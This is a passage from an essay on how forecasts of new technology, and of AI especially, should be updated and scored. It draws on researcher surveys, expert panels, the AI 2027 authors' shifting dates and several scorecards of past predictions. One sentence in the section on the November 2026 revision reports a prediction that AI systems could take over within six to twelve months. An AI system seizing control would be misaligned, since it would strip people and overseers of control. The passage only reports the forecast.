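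In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to human-level AI, deliberately ignoring almost everything about AI except how long and how hard people had tried to build it. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his basic model treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. His best guess was an 8 per cent chance by 2036. Sevilla and Erdil's formula would give about 19 per cent if we count 65 years of failure from 1956. Davidson's figure is lower because he thought success in the first year was much less likely than their formula implies.

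He also tried counting researchers and computing power instead of years, which can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the total effort ever spent on a problem doubles every five years. The next five years will then contain as much effort as the whole past, so Sevilla and Erdil's formula, applied to effort, gives an even chance of success within them. As long as the doubling continues and nobody succeeds, forecasters could reasonably repeat that five-year forecast each time.

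### A date tied to a trend

A forecaster who extends a measured trend has much less excuse for moving her date. Suppose a quantity has to double ten times and has been doubling every two years, so she predicts arrival in year 20. If it has doubled five times after ten years, five doublings remain and her date is still year 20. If it has doubled only four times, each doubling has taken two and a half years on average. At that pace the remaining six will take fifteen years, so her date should move to year 25.

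The three kinds of forecast start with the same date and then separate:

| Basis of the forecast | Date at the start | After 10 years without arrival | After 20 years without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, constant hazard rate | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| Hazard rate learned by waiting | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
| Threshold on a trend that holds | Year 20 | Year 20 | The date has failed |

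If her date slips while the trend holds, she must have changed the threshold or based the date on something else all along. If the quantity reaches the threshold and the technology still doesn't come, she was wrong to think that level was enough. She can set a higher threshold, but she needs a new reason for it.

Turchi recalls that people used to tell the thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines too, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Engineers could build, test and improve those engines quickly, which gave forecasters a way to measure progress besides counting years. Most fusion experiments are too large and expensive to build and improve that quickly.

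Fusion researchers can at least measure some of the progress they still need to make. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. Arianna Gleason, a fusion scientist, told Gizmodo that those lasers fire one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. To predict a date from that gap, a forecaster would also have to know how fast engineers are closing it.

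### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she may hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Probability theorists call this the law of total expectation. On the forum LessWrong it has the name *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If E is some event she may observe and H is arrival by a fixed year, then

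P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Take the constant hazard rate again, with a median of exactly twenty years. At the start, the chance of arrival by year 20 is 50 per cent. There is a 29.3 per cent chance that the technology arrives by year 10, in which case the probability rises to 100 per cent. There is a 70.7 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case ten years remain and the probability falls to 29.3 per cent. The average is

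0.293 × 100% + 0.707 × 29.3% ≈ 50%

The forecaster can therefore predict that her probability will probably fall. This doesn't justify lowering it in advance, because the less likely change, a jump to certainty, would be much larger. Anyone who looks at her record in year 10 and finds that the technology hasn't arrived sees only the case in which her probability fell.

The philosopher Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example in which an estimate will probably rise. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8 per cent. Most likely she will see no sign, and the figure will rise to 10 per cent. But there is a one in five chance that she will see the sign and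 the figure will fall to zero.

The rule also implies that a forecaster should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that her probability will double. If she says 10 per cent today and sees a 60 per cent chance of saying 20 per cent next year, her average forecast for next year is at least 12 per cent, so she should already be saying more than 10. Carlsmith shows that someone who breaks the rule can lose money. Suppose she gives an event a 20 per cent chance if the next AI model is impressive, but will say 50 per cent once she has seen such a model. Today she will agree that, if the model impresses her, she will sell for $30 a bet that pays $100 if the event happens. When the model does impress her, she will have to sell the bet for $30 even though she now thinks it is worth $50.

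There is also a limit to how much a forecaster can reasonably change her mind. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin 2019) compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much her uncertainty falls. If movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), then for a rational forecaster the movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average. In the constant-rate example, both come to about 0.10 over the first ten years. A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent has only 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, but swinging from 30 to 70 per cent and back adds 0.32 of movement. One such case may be bad luck, but a forecaster who does this regularly is overreacting to the news.

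### When the next year looks better and the whole prospect worse

Some predictions concern a limited window, and there a long wait can be encouraging and discouraging at once. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is somewhere in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. As the searcher opens empty drawers, the probabilities change as follows:

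| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Only 12 of 61 students saw that the first chance falls while the second rises, and none gave the right numbers. Many kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 per cent no matter how many drawers were empty.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a technology will arrive within eight years, with each year equally likely, is in the same position. If seven years pass without it, and she has no other evidence, she can truthfully say that arrival in the coming year looks more likely than ever. But she should also admit that her prediction will probably fail.

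### Questions for a forecaster whose date has moved

It helps most to know whether the forecaster gave a probability distribution, because that implies what her later forecasts should be if nothing arrives and she learns nothing else. Suppose she gave 29 per cent by year 10 and 50 per cent by year 20. If the technology has not arrived by year 10, she should then give about 30 per cent for its arrival by year 20. If she predicted only a single year, readers have no such figure to compare with her later forecast. It also helps if she said in advance what would change her mind, because that makes it harder for her to change the standard later.

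A forecaster who claims to follow the news should sometimes move her date earlier as well as later. The exception is a forecaster who has only a known hazard rate to go on, since only the arrival itself can bring her date forward. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard somebody say that he would accept experimental evidence as a reason for worry about AI, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. That breaks the rule about averages, because if a result would make him more worried, its absence has to make him at least slightly less worried.

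Finally, a wrong prediction should have a consequence for the forecaster, such as a lost bet or a worse public score. Otherwise she can name whatever date suits her audience.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Nora and Felix, predict when a robot will be able to do all the housework in an ordinary home. In 2000 both say 2020, in 2010 both say 2030, and in 2020 both say 2040.

In 2000 Nora published a 29 per cent chance that the robot would arrive by 2010, a 50 per cent chance by 2020 and a 75 per cent chance by 2040. She wrote that she would bring her 50 per cent date forward by about five years if a robot could tidy a kitchen it had never seen. Neither had happened by 2010, so she then gave a 29 per cent chance of arrival by 2020, as her original figures implied. In 2014 a robot appeared to pass her kitchen test, and she moved her 50 per cent date from 2034 to 2029. Three years later it emerged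 that the company had trained the robot in that very kitchen, and she moved the date back to 2037. She had also bet $1,000 at even odds that the robot would arrive by 2020, and she paid when it did not.

Felix gave no probabilities and made no bets. In 2010 he said that progress had been faster than anyone expected and that the robot would arrive by 2030. He called the kitchen robot proof that he was right, but didn't mention it again after 2017. In 2020 he said that progress was still speeding up and named 2040. If ten years of news had been better than he expected, his date should have moved earlier, but he moved it later each time without naming any bad news.

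A reader can check why Nora's date moved but can learn nothing from the change in Felix's, even though Felix may still be right about 2040 and Nora's hazard rate may be much too high.

A forecaster should not defend an old forecast just to look consistent. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. By his own rule, he should have given such a large increase less than a 50 per cent chance. He concedes that he may have had no new evidence for the increase and may have been wrong before, in which case it is best to say "oops" and correct the number.

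### What a run of misses shows

Enough missed dates count against a forecasting method, even if each miss has a good explanation. Suppose Nora uses her method on ten unrelated technologies and gives each a median arrival time of twenty years. If the method is sound, about five should arrive within twenty years, and the chance that none does is about one in a thousand.

Even a shorter run of misses should change a reader's mind. Suppose he is 80 per cent confident that the forecaster's method is sound, so that half of the events she predicts happen by her median dates. The alternative he considers is that the method is badly biased and only a tenth do. A miss has a probability of 0.5 if the method is sound and 0.9 if it is biased. After five independent misses, his odds that the method is sound fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.21 to 1, and his confidence falls to 17 per cent.

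Misses about a single technology need more careful counting. A forecaster who repeats "in twenty years" every January from 1980 to 1999 makes twenty predictions, but they cover many of the same years, so their failures are not twenty independent misses. If she instead repeats it only after the last date has passed, and her hazard rate is right, she has a one in eight chance of missing three times in a row. Three such misses are weak evidence against her rate, but she should probably lower it. A forecaster who learns the rate from experience lowers it automatically, and after sixty years without the technology, her median wait is eighty years.

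A forecaster can also make a run of errors in one direction without being irrational. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied professional forecasts of American interest rates from 1981 to 2019, in which errors tended to be followed by others in the same direction. They then simulated forecasters who followed Bayes' theorem perfectly but didn't know how interest rates behave in the long run. The simulated forecasters began in 1951 with the reasonable belief that rates were fairly stable, as they had been for most of American history, and made the same kinds of errors as the real ones. In further simulations, they were still far from the truth after seventy years. So Nora could reason perfectly and still predict dates that are too early all her life because of what she believed at the start, though her readers would be right to discount those dates.

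Holden Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a few decades of failure to build transformative AI are weak evidence against success in the next few, whereas thousands of years of failure would be strong evidence. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a similar result. Its 19 per cent chance of success within fifteen years would fall to 0.5 per cent after 3,000 years of failure.

Failed dates count mainly against the method that produced them. If somebody guessed in 1960 that human-level AI was twenty years away, his failure is only weak evidence against a forecast based on METR's time horizon, which will have to be judged by its own results. But the forecaster's record matters too if she changes methods after every miss. If her first five methods all gave dates that were too early, readers should expect the sixth to do the same.

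## How AI forecasts have moved and how they scored

Readers can now check the records of several AI forecasters, much as they could check Nora's. One research group has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, and *AI 2027* publishes revised dates every few months. Most of these forecasts come with a definition and a probability.

### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, which had cleaned up Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The first two had 352 and 738 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the largest, for which the team emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for an answer and heard from 2,778 people, or 15 per cent. Researchers with more than a thousand citations replied about two-thirds as often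 as average, so the sample leans slightly towards junior researchers.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because "every task" includes physical work.

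The combined answers gave an even chance of such machines by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' preliminary account of the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38. It then shrank by another 14 years in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, but AI Impacts also recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, so the two groups of respondents were not quite alike.

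A median of 2047 still allows for much earlier dates. The same respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, a figure that VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported near the top.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", reports the fourth survey. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so they reflect what researchers believed before almost two years of very fast progress.

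### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They had to say when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks. (A year earlier it had been 2164.)

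These answers are inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but it was only about what machines "could be built" to do. Perhaps people who think about occupations picture a particular surgeon or plumber and notice more of the difficulties.

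A smaller change of wording also moved the date. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of beating people at every task. It asked the other half for the chance after a given number of years. The median answers were:

| Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
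| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

The typical respondent put a 50% chance twenty years away under one wording and forty years away under the other. AI Impacts had assigned the wordings at random, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect a real difference of opinion between the two groups.

The answers also varied widely from person to person. Respondents gave a mean estimate of about 784,000 years for all occupations to have an even chance of being automatable, because a few of them entered huge numbers. AI Impacts avoids this problem by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the probabilities instead of the years.

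Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations and used the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. This gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He found that people had quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, and he advises against quoting any single year. His 2073 date depends on using the median, and he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Respondents disagreed widely under any method. The middle half of them gave full automation by 2048 anything from a 1 per cent to a 60 per cent chance.

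A journalist who wrote in 2024 that researchers expected human-level AI in 2047 had therefore picked an early date from several defensible ones. The change between surveys is more informative than any of the dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the questions have stayed almost identical, so any bias from the wording in 2023 was probably also present in 2022.

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier, and now centre on the 2030s. They think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the case. It does, but less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet on markets and build models all read about the same new AI systems.

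### An expert panel in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's responses between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The institute defined AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panel members then estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed.

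The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. If it does happen, they expect it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives

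0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2050, and an even chance only in about 2057. (Multiplying the medians of two questions is a rough method, but it shows the size of the difference.)

The definition makes the date later too. A single occupation that AI couldn't do would delay AGI, even if AI had already transformed all the others. The panel also forecast AI's importance on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them therefore seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the institute's definition.

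One of the panel's short-range forecasts was mostly fulfilled before the survey closed. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, using METR's measure. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, more than four-fifths of the way from the earlier record to the median forecast.

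### The dates of the *AI 2027* authors

The AI Futures Project uses three main milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
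- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this AGI.

The median dates of the two lead forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved as follows:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
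| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. When the newspapers covered the December forecast, they compared an old modal date with a new median. The January clarification from the AI Futures Project describes another mistake, made by the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. The group's website showed dates based on Lifland's assumptions, but these papers implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. Lifland's date for the Automated Coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, so the mistake made Kokotajlo's change of mind look much bigger than it was. The website said whose assumptions it used, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

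AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates moved earlier again in April. New models had kept METR's time horizon growing fast. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. That change shortens the wait by a little over one and a half doublings, or about six months at his new pace. It is harder for a reader to check than the doubling time, because it rests on his impression of one model.

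The group also estimated the date by comparing events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. At 65 per cent of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so AI would take over coding in late 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 per cent.

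The figures behind this average varied widely. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted at that point. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. This was a good objection, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

On 16 August the AI Futures Project published another update, which moved its dates only slightly earlier. The project had been inconsistent about whether its dates allowed for delays such as government restrictions, and it now clarified that they assumed companies would go as fast as was technically feasible. Someone who agrees with the project about the technology but expects governments to intervene would therefore predict later dates.

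### The revision of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group changed its dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

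They calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure where it had been furthest behind. They admit that they did not expect this. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

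When something this unlikely seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose a report like METR's had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if AI's effect was that large, and a 5 per cent chance if it was smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model would then raise the probability of the large effect from 4 per cent to only about 29 per cent. To accept METR's figure, the authors had to conclude that their model had been too confident, which is reasonable for a model that nobody had tested at this stage of AI development. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

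They still used the model for one of their new estimates. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect reached 1.7 by November, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Those futures are among the most extreme the model can produce, so an early date is unsurprising. Also requiring the effect to have been only 1.2 in May moved the median date later, because the growth since May looked less steep.

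Their simpler methods extend recent trends. One uses "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third uses the speed-ups that staff report, and gives mid-2028. The forecasters note that these trends leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the dates could be too late. A weakness of these methods is that they rely heavily on a few months of data from one company.

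The authors wanted to publish quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also used the post to call for a pause in frontier AI development. Others changed their forecast dates after the same report. According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

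Kokotajlo's record suggests that he responds to evidence, since he has moved his date in both directions and given his reasons each time. But within twenty months his dates moved about two years later and then most of the way back, and one report accounted for much of the change in November. If METR's estimate is too high, he will probably move his date later again.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

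Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI for 2030 or 2050, but many people have also predicted what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026. Two weeks before METR's report, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such predictions with what happened. These are some of his results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
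| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

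Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most people did, so most other forecasts were further off than his. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Respondents in 2023 had said about 2050, so a year of progress in chatbots had not made researchers more hopeful about mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the survey, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd had given the milestone a 7 per cent chance of being reached by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few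 people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks tiny, and a forecaster who expects another two points a year would predict 10 per cent three years later. But if the score is doubling every year, it will reach 32 per cent. (Doubling has to stop before 100 per cent, so the method works only while scores are low.)

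Todd has a stake in the result. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and encourages them to work on risks from AI. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype, so evidence that almost everybody was too cautious also supports his position. But most of his figures are easy to check, and he reports his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high.

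Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research. People who expected human-level AI soon therefore seem to have been better at predicting the next year's test results, which is a point in favour of their longer-range views.

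The strength of this point depends on how closely the tests are connected with the arrival of AGI. Forecasting tournaments ask about tests because tests have clear scores, and AI companies train their models to do well on tasks with clear scores. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years, and that models have sometimes seen the questions during training. The five errors in the table are also not independent, since forecasters who misjudged the general pace of improvement since 2024 would have missed all five.

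Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. People who define AGI by AI's economic effects have therefore had much less reason to change their predicted date than people who define it by AI's test performance.

### Company leaders and Musk's dates

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too early rather than too late, and only slightly. He suggests as a rule of thumb that if they said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to eighteen.

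Forecasters appear to do much worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger. By September the site had settled five well-known predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

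The two verdicts differ partly because the website marks a prediction as missed once its date has passed, even if it comes true soon afterwards. Amodei was wrong about 2025, but by late 2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies. The website also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Five cases are too few to show how reliable company leaders are, and Todd's rule is a better guide to how much to adjust their dates.

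In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, which the website also counts as a miss. Marcus complained that Musk then moved the date to the end of 2027 without drawing attention to the change. If so, the new date is as uninformative as Felix's.

Musk's first guess has not yet failed by Todd's rule. Musk allowed about twenty months, and three times that would run until April 2029. The same adjustment to his prediction of August 2026 gives a range from the end of 2027 to August 2030. But Todd worked out his rule from short-range predictions about fairly concrete results, and it may not hold for a machine that is better than people at everything digital. Also, if someone keeps predicting the same event a year or two ahead and it eventually happens, the latest prediction will look nearly right, so a fair score has to include all the earlier ones.

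Anthropic has said that it expects what Amodei calls "powerful" AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will have clearly refuted this by the middle of that year. It also criticises the company because only some of its statements sound like a probability above 50 per cent, which will make the result harder to score. The post did predict impressive systems by early 2027, which might make research engineering at AI companies about twice as fast, but Anthropic's staff were already reporting larger speed-ups in 2026. The post may well be right that Anthropic's date is too early, yet have underestimated how quickly AI would become useful to researchers.

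### A sceptic who keeps score

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who described Pattie Maes's talk in Linz, has recorded his doubts unusually carefully. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel for the next 32 years, and promised to score them every New Year's Day. Under the rules in Brooks (2019), each prediction says an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain date, "by" a certain date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. He colours a prediction green if it was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. After the first year, five were green and none were wrong.

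The scoring rules favour a pessimist because most of Brooks's predictions give an earliest date but no latest one. Such a prediction turns green if the event hasn't happened by the earliest date, however long it takes after that. His prediction about robot hands with real dexterity is a better test because it has both limits: they would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040. Brooks said he might eventually use a lighter blue for things that still hadn't happened many years after his earliest date.

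Some of the earliest dates Brooks thought possible have turned out to be too late. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. The service meets his condition of no remote driving, since Waymo's remote staff only advise the cars. On a plain reading he was about eight years too pessimistic. He also predicted that before 2023 no laboratory would demonstrate a program that could hold a long conversation without falling into obvious patterns. ChatGPT came out a month before 2023 began, though it is debatable whether its first version met his standard.

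Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This prediction is hard to score because language models could be either that next big thing or the greatest success of deep learning.

His boldest predictions are about machines that move in the physical world, and most of them are still open. He predicted that a robot that could navigate almost any American home would not exist even in a laboratory before 2026, or at an affordable price before 2035. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. If the researchers' date of 2047 for machines that can do every task is right, he will probably have to colour the dog prediction red.
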